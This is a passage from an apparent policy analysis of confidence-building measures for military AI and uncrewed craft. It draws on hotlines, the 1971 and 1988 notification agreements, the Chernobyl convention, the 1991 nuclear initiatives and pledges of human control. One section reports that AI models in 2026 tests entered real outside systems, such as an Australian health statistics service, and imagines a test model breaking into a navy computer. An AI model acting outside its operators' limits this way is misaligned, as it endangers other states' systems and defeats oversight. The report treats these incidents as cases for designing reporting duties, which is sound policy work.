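The ten-second limit in the second rule is based on the distance in the third. Two vessels heading straight for each other at 30 knots each close a kilometre in about 32 seconds. If A's vessel loses contact at that distance and signals ten seconds later, B's captain has about 22 seconds left to react. With a one-minute delay, the signal would come too late. Aircraft close much faster and would need a larger distance.

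Under the first rule, a vessel shows whether it is armed, not how autonomous it is. Horowitz and Scharre considered markings for levels of autonomy but acknowledged that governments might have reasons to lie and that observers could misread an honest signal. Weapons on deck are sometimes visible, and B can compare a broadcast position with its own radar. B cannot check compliance with the fourth rule until a weapon fires. A could accept weapons that lock when they lose contact only if it trusted B not to jam them, so the third and fourth rules depend on each other.

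Suppose A flies a swarm of 200 small drones near B's ships. The crews couldn't read the markings on a drone the size of a large bird, and the armed light would mean little if each drone were itself a bomb.

The distance rule would cause more trouble. If each drone had a one-in-a-thousand chance per hour of straying inside the kilometre, the chance that at least one of the 200 did so in a given hour would be

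1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

Over ten hours it would rise to about 86%, so A could operate a very reliable swarm and still break the rule on most days. The figures also depend on the drones failing independently, but a shared software fault could send dozens of them towards the same ship.

Treating the swarm as one object would make more sense. A would announce a block of sea and airspace, keep all 200 drones inside it, and assign one officer to answer calls about any of them. The 1972 agreement already provides for three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Such notice works for an exercise, but in a crisis A might want to launch within the hour and would be reluctant to tell B where to look.

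The fourth rule would also be hard to apply. The swarm would lose much of its speed if an officer had to approve every target separately, but if one approval covered the whole swarm, the officer might not know what any single drone was about to hit. For peacetime, A and B could simply agree not to fly armed swarms near each other's ships, although B often could not tell whether a small drone carried explosives.

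An uncrewed submarine fails almost every part of the test. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a submerged vehicle cannot broadcast its position or answer a call by radio. Nobody can see its markings. B cannot keep 500 metres away from a vehicle it has not detected, and A will not reveal the vehicle's position, because its value depends on staying hidden.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to signal when they are exercising with submerged submarines, but it has no rules for encounters between submarines.

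Requiring an officer's approval to fire is also a problem, because an undersea vehicle would usually have to come near the surface to get it, and B could find and attack it there. Submarines faced a similar rule in the First World War, according to Horowitz and Scharre. The old law of capture at sea in effect required them to surface before attacking merchant ships, which left them exposed, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A surfacing rule for armed undersea vehicles might survive in peacetime, when they have no need to fire, but it would probably not last beyond the first days of a war.

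Two narrower duties look more realistic. A malfunctioning vehicle would have to surface and send a distress signal, and whoever found it would have to leave it alone or return it. The 2014 rules between the United States and China already discourage each side from boarding or salvaging the other's military vessels without consent. Extending that protection to uncrewed craft would cover cases like China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016.

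### Whether empty machines invite harassment

A pilot who clips another aircraft's propeller may kill its crew and start a crisis, but risks much less if the aircraft is uncrewed. Critics of rules for uncrewed craft can therefore argue that rivals will harass such craft regardless of the rules. The Black Sea collision fits this argument, and Breaking Defense reports that Russian pilots also harassed American drones over Syria.

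The same fact can make each incident less dangerous. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf region. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The United States did not attack Russia over the Reaper either. Shugart describes a paradox in which rivals may engage in more "bloodless violence" but also have more room to back down.

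Whether the overall danger rises depends on how much more often rivals harass drones than they harassed crewed aircraft. Suppose an incident with a drone is one tenth as likely to lead to fighting as one with a crewed aircraft. The total danger then halves if harassment is five times as frequent and doubles if it is twenty times as frequent. Nobody has reliable figures for the frequency of harassment or the risk of escalation, and both could change quickly if a damaged drone fell on a crewed ship.

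A "shoot-second" declaration would not deter this kind of harassment, because the Russian fighters never fired. A rule that makes uncrewed vessels turn away could even encourage it. If B's captains knew that A's vessels always give way, they could force them out of the strait by sailing straight at them, or have fishing boats do it. B might also approach just to see how the machines react, which the CNAS report notes could help a rival learn about an uncrewed system's programming.

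A's vessels could therefore give way to avoid a collision and then return to their course, while A recorded the encounter and raised it at the annual review. The two governments could also agree that damaging a machine breaks the rules just as damaging a crewed ship does, and that whoever causes the damage pays for it. The 1989 agreement is a precedent for the rule on damage, since it treats harm to personnel and damage to equipment together. A government that rewards its pilots for wrecking a drone might refuse to pay, but the owner could pursue a claim instead of having to either ignore the loss or shoot back.

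## Duties to report accidents and launches

If state A's vessel damages state B's frigate, the rules for encounters give B grounds for a complaint, but B may still have to ask A what went wrong. Under a reporting duty, A must tell B without being asked. Governments have accepted such duties for nuclear accidents and missile launches.

A usable reporting duty has four parts. It specifies which events a government must report, how soon, and what each report must contain at minimum, so that governments can't send empty messages. The receiving side also needs an office with staff on duty who know whom to alert.

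| | US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A possible nuclear detonation, or trouble with a missile-warning system, that could lead to nuclear war | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine |
| **Deadline** | Immediately | "Forthwith" | At least 24 hours before launch |
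| **Minimum content** | None | Time, place and nature of the accident, then further details | Date, launch area and impact area |
| **Receiving office** | The hotline, for urgent messages | National contact points and the UN's nuclear agency | Risk-reduction centres in both capitals |

### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1971 agreement alongside the talks that led to the missile limits of 1972. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), Moscow asked for joint action against attacks by third countries and for restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. Washington instead proposed duties to give notice, which make up most of the final text.

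The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires the two governments to tell each other about any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They must also tell each other when their missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or when there are signs of interference with those systems.

The word "unexplained" means that a government must report before it knows the cause. The clause on warning systems is also unusual because it puts a duty on the government that sees something alarming, even if that government did nothing to cause it. A strange track on an American radar could therefore lead to a message to Moscow before anyone in Washington had decided whether it was a missile.

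The main weakness of both duties is that they apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judges that for itself. A government that reports interference with its warning system also reveals that the system may miss some launches, and it would least want to reveal this when it expects an attack.

### Risk-reduction centres and launch notices

In November 1983 a working group in the US Congress proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. The two governments eventually built more modest centres, whose staff exchange routine notices in agreed formats over satellite links separate from the hotline. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centres were never meant to manage crises. Their staff meet at least once a year, and the messages are confidential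 unless both sides agree otherwise.

In November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev asked experts to study the idea of nuclear risk reduction centres. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in September 1987, and the centres opened on 1 April 1988. The two governments can add new kinds of notice by agreement, and they later used the centres to send notices under several arms treaties. They could add AI incidents in the same way. Each side is already allowed to send extra messages as a sign of "good will".

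Advance notice of missile launches was one of the first additions. Reagan had proposed it in 1982, and negotiators had drafted the procedures as part of a larger treaty on long-range weapons. In May 1988 the United States suggested signing that part separately. According to a White House fact sheet in the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets agreed on a Sunday and handed over a draft very similar to the American one. The ministers signed on Tuesday 31 May, and the agreement took effect at once.

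The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) protects secrets by letting governments be vague about some details of a launch. For a launch from a submarine, the notice needs to name only a quarter of an ocean, or a particular sea or bay. A quarter of the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres, so the notice hardly helps anyone hunting the submarine. The notice must give coordinates for the impact area, though the launching state chooses the area's size. The other side still learns when to expect a missile and where it should land. Each notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require a new one.

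Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruptions to these launch notices. Russia says it kept sending them after it suspended New START in 2023, and in 2024 it told the United States in advance that it was firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. That notice made the United States less likely to misread the launch, but it did not restrain the attack. Compliance records are largely confidential, so the best evidence that the agreement works is that neither government has accused the other of breaking it.

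### The Norwegian rocket and the centre that never opened

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch to Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of Russia's warning radars. Russian officers mistook the rocket for a missile attack from American submarines. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, whose aides brought out the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radar crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists still disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

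The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on launch notifications did not cover Norway's 1995 rocket launch, which was neither American nor a long-range missile. Norway still gave enough notice and the right information, but the message did not get from the Russian office that received it to the crew watching the radar. An hourly test like the one on the 1963 hotline checks only the line between two capitals, so finding this gap would have required a drill in which the radar crew itself had to reply.

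The scare strengthened the case for a more ambitious arrangement. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share data from their warning systems, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians were to staff it around the clock, so a Russian officer who saw an unusual radar track could have asked an American colleague there about it. A second memorandum, in December 2000, called for notices before and after launches of space rockets and many shorter-range missiles.

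The centre never opened. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Bush administration put missile defence first, and the two governments also disagreed over funding, liability and taxes. Russia refused to carry out the second memorandum while the United States pursued missile defence in Europe. The two governments tried again under President Obama, then gave up after Russia violated the 1987 missile treaty.

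Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones tend to fail. The record of these two governments fits that conclusion, because launch notices continued through the same disputes that stopped the centre. Timing may also explain the difference, since negotiators finished the 1988 agreement while relations were improving, and the centre did not have that advantage after 2000.

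Narrow agreements can leave out weapons that are later launched by accident. Since 2005, India and Pakistan have had to give each other at least 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, at a press conference. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that India launched it deliberately.

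### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Moscow took nearly three days to disclose the accident, and by then workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet inquiry, later said that officials had not understood how large the accident was or realised that contamination would cross the border, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

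Soviet experts had helped write advice for this situation, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, had published in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*. The guidelines recommended contact points available 24 hours a day, a way to confirm that a notice was genuine, and frequent tests of the communication lines, but they were not binding. When reporters asked what a convention would have changed in April, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

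On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to call a meeting of government experts. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on a text by consensus on 15 August, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September. It entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion.

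The convention's trigger and list of required details closely follow the guidelines, which saved the experts a great deal of drafting. The accident made countries willing to agree. The American expert told the meeting that the United States had made a proposal in 1981, but that other countries had not been ready for such conventions until recently.

The convention could also take effect quickly because it needed the consent of only three states, which they could give simply by signing, followed by a thirty-day wait. It could therefore enter into force without binding the main nuclear powers. The United States ratified it only in September 1988 and Britain in February 1990, according to the IAEA's 1997 status list. However, in September 1986 most countries with working nuclear power plants promised to observe it voluntarily until it took effect, and the text allows a state to apply it provisionally.

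Under the convention, as the Centre for International Law reproduces it, a government must first tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the radioactive material, the weather and any protective measures. The cause may be "assumed or established", so a government cannot wait for its engineers to finish investigating. It must also send updates and, as far as practicable, answer follow-up questions promptly. The duty covers accidents at private companies as well as at state plants.

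### What the convention left out

The experts' hardest dispute was over nuclear weapons. Many delegations wanted governments to report accidents with weapons too, and Iran proposed including weapons tests. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose including either, explicitly or implicitly. The compromise was a short extra article under which states "may notify" other accidents. The five states recognised as nuclear powers at the time all pledged to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour, but the convention does not oblige them to.

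The trigger is also vague. A release must be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, but the text sets no numerical threshold. The Swiss expert pointed out that European governments had already interpreted the international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl. The convention dropped a more practical test from the 1985 guidelines, which was based on a plant's emergency plan. Under that test, the neighbour would be told at once if operators had to alert local authorities and the plant's emergency zone reached across the border.

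In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that its plant was the source. The levels measured in Europe were too low to harm health, so even if Russia had admitted responsibility, it might have been unclear whether the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident required a report. *Chernobyl*, a law journal note on nuclear regulation, recommends extending the convention to lesser incidents, which would reduce this uncertainty.

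The experts also left out compensation. Western European governments said the Chernobyl accident had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to consider paying. It would have found it much harder to sign a convention that made states pay for the accidents they reported. Iran's proposal to mention advance emergency planning also failed, because the United States objected. The convention therefore requires contact points that are always available but does not require anyone to practise using them.

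### Which AI incidents to report

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models, for example, entered those of the Australian health statistics service. These incidents are a good test for a definition of a reportable accident, because nobody fired a weapon and the operators were private companies.

A reporting duty between A and B could apply when three conditions are all met:

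1. An AI system or uncrewed craft belongs to the state's armed forces, its agencies or a company under its jurisdiction.
2. It acts outside the limits its operator set, or stops obeying commands, whether or not anyone knows why.
3. It enters, damages or endangers the other state's armed forces, government computers or essential services such as power and hospitals.

The first condition follows the 1986 convention, and the second takes the idea of an unexplained incident from the 1971 agreement. The third replaces the word "serious" with a list that officials can check.

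Under this definition, A would have to report the runaway patrol vessel and a model that strayed into B's health statistics service, even if the model had read no patient records. A would not have to report a model that strayed into a foreign shoe shop's website, which the company and the shop could resolve themselves. Nor would it have to report a false alarm on its own radar, unless A and B added a clause like the 1971 one on warning systems.

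The list of protected systems also keeps the number of reports manageable. Suppose organisations in A run a million AI tasks a day, and one in 100,000 strays into somebody else's system, causing ten incidents a day. If one in a hundred of those incidents involves a protected system in B, A sends about three reports a month instead of 300, and B's duty officers are more likely to read them. These rates are invented, and reports may not arrive evenly, since one faulty model running in thousands of copies could produce a month's reports in an hour.

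The definition has a gap that rewording cannot close. An agent that state A's intelligence service sends into state B's network is acting within its operator's limits, so A would not have to report it. If B found the agent, A could call it an accident, so B would have reason to doubt any report that A sent afterward.

A reporting deadline needs a clear starting point. A company may not notice for weeks that its model has left a test network, and a government cannot report a breach it doesn't know about. State A could require companies to inform it within 12 hours of the first sign of a breach, which would leave the government 12 hours to inform State B. The deadline should not depend on when experts finish assessing the damage, because the Soviet Union's excuse for its delay in reporting the 1986 Chernobyl accident was that it had not yet understood the damage.

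### A 24-hour report that keeps secrets

Suppose a company in country A tests how well a model can break into computers. A wrong setting connects the test network to the internet, and the model enters a supply computer belonging to country B's navy. A could report the following within a day.

| Subject | What A reports | What A can keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A test program entered the computer without permission | The purpose of the test |
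| Time and place | First and last known entry, and the computer's network address | The layout of the company's own network |
| Effects | Files the program is known to have copied or changed | The full record of what the program did |
| Present state | Stopped at 3:10 a.m., or still running | How the operators stopped it |
| Protective steps | Disconnect the computer, change its passwords, check the listed files | The software flaw the program used, for now |
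| Cause | Unknown, or suspected | The model's code, training and test scores |
| Follow-up | A named contact and the time of the next update | |

Like the submarine notices, the report gives B the exact details it needs to act but stays vague about what A wants to protect. It still reveals something about A's capabilities, because B learns that a model in A got past the defences of B's navy. B will also want back whatever the program copied, and it cannot easily check that the company has deleted it.

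The software flaw is the hardest item to report. B needs to know about it to protect its other computers, but if the details leak, or B passes them to its own hackers, anyone using the same software becomes a target. Security researchers usually tell the software's maker first and publish the details after a fix is available. A could do the same and, in the meantime, tell B which computers to disconnect. A's intelligence service may object because it might want to use the flaw itself.

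Advance notice could also help. A might announce that a company will run a dangerous test on certain days and name the network addresses the test will use. If B then saw an intrusion from those addresses, it would have a possible innocent explanation. But a launch notice can also provide cover for an attack, a worry Alberque and colleagues raise about the India-Pakistan agreement, which allows several launches in one announced period. A notice for an AI test should therefore never bar B from acting against the intruder.

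### Blame and common categories

An official who reports an accident may be supplying evidence for a claim against their government or a case against a colleague. The problem is worse where careers depend on avoiding blame. The proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) quote a researcher who thinks that in the Chinese system "the impulse is to not be blamed for a mistake". A and B could agree that a report is not an admission of fault and that neither side may use it as evidence in a claim. B could still seek compensation but would have to prove its case with other evidence.

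American aviation handles a similar fear by separating reports from punishment. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies could likewise report to a technical body instead of the ministry that might fine them. The workshop's participants suggested a body modelled on the teams that respond to computer security emergencies, as well as a shared database of security incidents involving large AI models. Companies could remove identifying details or report through a trusted third party. Participants did not settle what counts as an incident, why companies would take part, or how to ensure accurate reports without exposing trade secrets and users' data.

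A shared database would help engineers learn from many failures, and its entries could wait for careful analysis. The 24-hour report, however, has to reach a rival government before that government decides how to respond. It also cannot be anonymous, because B has to know whose program is in its computer.

Both reporting duties would work better if governments used common categories. Godek and Elmgren propose a US-China dialogue that would begin with shared definitions, then move to routine information sharing, notification procedures and joint reviews after incidents. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could carry urgent reports. Governments may take time to agree on terms, but they can begin by exchanging lists of their own. Puscas cites the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose members decided in 2013 to share lists of national terms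 for cyber security, with a common glossary as a later goal.

A first report should classify an incident by what people can observe. Sisson's three types of technical failure classify incidents by cause, which suits a joint review months later. On the first night, the reporting state may not know the cause, but it can tell the other state whether the system entered a network, moved towards a ship or fired a weapon, and whether anyone has been able to stop it.

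## Matching pledges made without a treaty

One government can start a matching pledge alone, while a hotline, a set of encounter rules or a reporting duty requires a text that both governments accept. State A announces that it will stop doing something, begins to keep the promise, and invites state B to do the same. B can reply with a speech a week later. Neither leader needs a ratification vote or an inspector.

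Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out a version of this idea in 1962. A government would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whatever its rival did, and offer larger ones if the rival responded. Each concession had to leave the government's ability to retaliate intact.

The government that goes first bears the cost before it knows whether the other will follow. Let c be what the restraint costs A, b what A gains if B matches it, and m the probability that B does. The pledge pays if

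mb > c

If A gains 10 from a matching pledge and loses 1 by restraining itself, its pledge is worthwhile when the chance of a match is above one in ten. If A loses 8, the chance must be above four in five. Governments therefore tend to pledge not to do things they barely want to do, which makes these pledges quick to produce but limits how much they restrain anyone.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

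In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within days, but it left President George H.W. Bush unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, or who would control it if the country broke up. Tactical weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, seemed the easiest to steal. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* recounts that Bush told advisers in early September to draft proposals. He announced the results on television on 27 September.

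The United States had little use for many of the weapons Bush gave up, so c in the inequality above was close to zero. A study for General Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and troublesome, and because accurate conventional weapons could largely replace them. Paul Warnke, a former chief arms negotiator, said of Bush's offer that "it doesn't cost us a damn thing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Experts React Favorably*.

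Bush promised to go ahead whatever Moscow did, and suggested steps Gorbachev could take in return. Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet pledges on behalf of Russia and added to them. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists the main promises on tactical weapons side by side.

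| Tactical weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Bring home and destroy | Destroy, along with nuclear mines |
| On surface ships and attack submarines | Remove in "normal circumstances" | Move to central storage; Yeltsin added destroying a third of sea-based weapons |
| For air defence | No pledge | Move to central storage; Yeltsin added destroying half |
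| Bombs for the air force | Keep | Yeltsin added halving the stock |

Both sides also took their long-range bombers off alert. By comparison, START, a treaty to cut the two governments' long-range nuclear weapons, took about twelve years. They began negotiating it in 1982, signed it in July 1991 and brought it into force in December 1994. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) recommends the 1991 method when formal talks face resistance, because a president can use it without the legislature's approval.

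The United States finished its withdrawals in 1992 and finished destroying weapons in 2003. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by the summer of 1992, even though the Soviet Union had dissolved. A treaty still under negotiation at the time of the dissolution would have lost one of its parties.

### Disputes that nobody could settle

Corin credits the initiatives with withdrawing perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest nuclear cut up to that time. Such figures are based on rough estimates. The American tactical arsenal fell by about 5,500 weapons, from an estimated 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 15,000 to 21,700 weapons, and the estimate for Russia in 2001 is 3,590. The uncertainty about the 1991 Soviet figure, 6,700 weapons, is larger than the whole American cut.

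American figures are inconsistent too. The United States pledged to eliminate all its Lance missile warheads, supposedly 850, but later documents showed that it had dismantled 1,170.

Since the promises came in speeches, nobody had defined which weapons they covered or what counted as eliminating one. The two sides exchanged no data and allowed no inspections. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not disclosed what had happened to several categories, including nuclear mines and artillery shells. The same year, a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out every pledge. In 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said the country had cut its tactical weapons by three quarters and put the rest in central storage.

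In 2020 the State Department concluded that Russia was breaking its promise to give up nuclear warheads for ground forces, because it had kept some for the Iskander, a short-range missile. A later State Department report found that Russia was complying, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Neither conclusion was based on an inspection, so the two countries had no agreed way to prove whether Russia was keeping its promise.

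Some doubt that the pledges caused the cuts. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have retired the weapons as obsolete anyway. The United States had already scrapped several tactical systems before Bush's pledge. But Bush went further than Powell's staff had recommended, and old weapons can stay in storage for years unless someone has a reason to remove them. The pledges probably made the cuts faster and somewhat deeper, though the two countries would have retired many of the weapons eventually.

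Both governments have since moved away from parts of the bargain without formally ending it. Under the 1991 pledge, the US Navy stored its nuclear cruise missiles ashore, and the Obama administration later retired them. Washington then decided to restore the capability, as the New Paradigms Forum's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks, Part II* explains. Russia told a conference in 2005 that it kept all its tactical weapons on its own territory, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* describes a nuclear storage site in Belarus as nearly complete. However, the large growth in Russian tactical weapons that the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not happened.

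Russia seems to have concluded early on that pledges were too easy to reverse. When the George W. Bush administration proposed that each country cut its long-range weapons without a treaty, Russia insisted on one, and the two sides signed it in 2002.

### The pledge not to test missiles on satellites

The Soviet Union matched America's 1991 pledges, but compliance was hard to check. Almost anyone with good radar can see a violation of a later American pledge on anti-satellite missiles, but neither Russia nor China has joined it.

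In November 2021 Russia destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track, according to the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security. Such fragments can stay in orbit for years and hit anyone's spacecraft, including those of the country that fired the missile.

Five months later, on 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies straight up to its target without first entering orbit. Harris invited other countries to make the same promise, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022).

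The United States gave up little by making the promise. It relies on satellites more than most countries, and it had shown no intention since the Cold War of fielding a missile dedicated to destroying them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out. The wording still allows the United States to fire such a missile at a simulated target, keep missile-defence interceptors that could hit a satellite, or use them in a war. It also allows tests of lasers, jammers, and satellites that attack other satellites.

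The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", in a statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). A successful test leaves debris that several governments and companies can trace to a launch. No state has to open a base or reveal how its missile works, so the conflict between transparency and secrecy that blocks many agreements hardly arises.

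Canada and New Zealand matched the US pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests within three months, and Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea did so by October 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on countries to make this pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*. By October 2023, 37 countries had made it. The campaign had almost stopped growing by January 2025, when the total was 38, less than a quarter of the number that had voted for the resolution.

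Only the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India have destroyed satellites in such tests. Of these, only the United States has made the pledge, so the other 37 countries that made it gave up tests they had never conducted. Russia and China voted against the resolution. They prefer a treaty banning weapons in space, which they first proposed in 2008. The United States objects that their draft lacks adequate means of verification and would not cover ground-launched missiles.

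It is too early to credit the pledge with preventing tests. No country is known to have carried out a destructive test in the three years after Harris spoke, but such tests were already rare. The Arms Control Association cited a Secure World Foundation count of 16 between 1968 and the pledge, or about three every ten years. If tests came at random at that rate, there would be about a 40% chance of three years without one even if no pledge had been made. The pledge did create a public standard, and governments that have accepted the same limit would now object to another Russian or Chinese test.

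### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement.

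The 2022 promise covers more than the Lima statement. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports a missile attack, a second one recommends a target, and a president orders the strike. The strike complies with the Lima statement because the president made the decision. The 2022 promise also covers the actions that inform a decision, so the three Western governments would have to show that humans controlled the warning and the recommendation too. How much control that requires is debatable, because officers cannot check every radar signal by hand.

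The difference matters more as AI does more of the work before a decision. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to its mission, particularly for analysing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). He worries that faster processing could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision. A general could rely on AI for all of the analysis and still keep the Lima promise.

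Russia has joined neither statement. Its published nuclear doctrine assigns the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, which implies a human choice, but the doctrine does not mention AI. Russia could probably endorse the Lima wording without changing any equipment, since even the Soviet Dead Hand system left the final decision to an officer in a bunker.

Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed for a broader commitment. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although four of them had already promised human control in their own statements. The four appear willing to accept the principle but not to let other countries define it or ask for proof.

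The same split appeared at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, the Associated Press reported in WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

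Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI when they met in Shenzhen the day before. If his account is right, the agreement covers more than nuclear weapons. No written statement released after the talks contains it. China's account called in general terms for keeping AI under human control.

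The only public wording is therefore what Bessent said on television. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then said in the same sentence that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would restrict far more than the other two.

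| Event | If the rule covers any military decision | If it covers only major operations |
|---|---|---|
| A computer launches a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A ship's defences automatically shoot down a missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| An uncrewed patrol vessel fires one shot at a frigate without approval | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| An officer launches a swarm that chooses its own targets for six hours | Unclear | Probably allowed |
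| An officer approves forty targets in two minutes | Allowed | Allowed |

The broad version would rule out automatic missile defence, which neither government is likely to have given up in an unpublished understanding. The narrow version is more believable, but it would not cover a single shot at a frigate, which might be too small to count as a major operation and still start a war.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who switches a system on in the morning is involved in what it does that afternoon. Human approval can be nominal, as in the last row, and China's 2022 definition of an unacceptable weapon does not cover a weapon that an operator can still call back. The two presidents could therefore have agreed on the same sentence while their armed forces understood it differently.

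For the most part, only a country's own officers could tell whether it had complied. If A's vessel fires at B's frigate, B sees the shot but not whether an officer approved it. A would say that an officer had if it wanted to appear to have kept its promise, or blame a software fault if it wanted the attack to appear unintended. The understanding has a little value because these excuses contradict each other: a government that has promised human involvement admits a breach whenever it blames the machine.

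Both armed forces still have the same reasons to delegate decisions to faster machines, although Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. The Shenzhen understanding is too vague for a naval programmer in either country to turn into code. The 1991 pledges were more specific, because they named categories of weapons, but they still led to thirty years of argument.

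It may still be a useful start. Officials could cite it when they draft the military memorandum the two governments promised in September, and a leader's personal endorsement can help a proposal through a reluctant defence ministry. For that to happen, both governments would have to publish the same sentence in English and Chinese and say which weapons and situations it covers.

### Making a pledge harder to break

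A president can quickly abandon a predecessor's political pledge, often without telling anyone. Governments can make this harder. In December 2024, for example, the US Congress enacted a statement of policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A later president who wanted to drop the principle would face opposition from Congress as well as criticism from abroad.

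A government can bind itself under international law by speaking in public, if it intends to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had done so when its president and ministers announced an end to atmospheric nuclear tests. France had signed no treaty on the subject. Few governments would want a court to read their promises about AI the same way, and a state that wants to avoid this can say that its pledge is only political.

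Choosing a restraint that the other side can observe helps more than the pledge's legal form. Suppose A announces that it will keep armed uncrewed vessels out of the disputed strait for twelve months, renew the pledge if B does the same, and give seven days' notice before ending it early. B can use radar to check this fairly well for larger vessels. If B does not match the pledge, A will have lost a year of armed uncrewed patrols, which it can partly replace with crewed ships.

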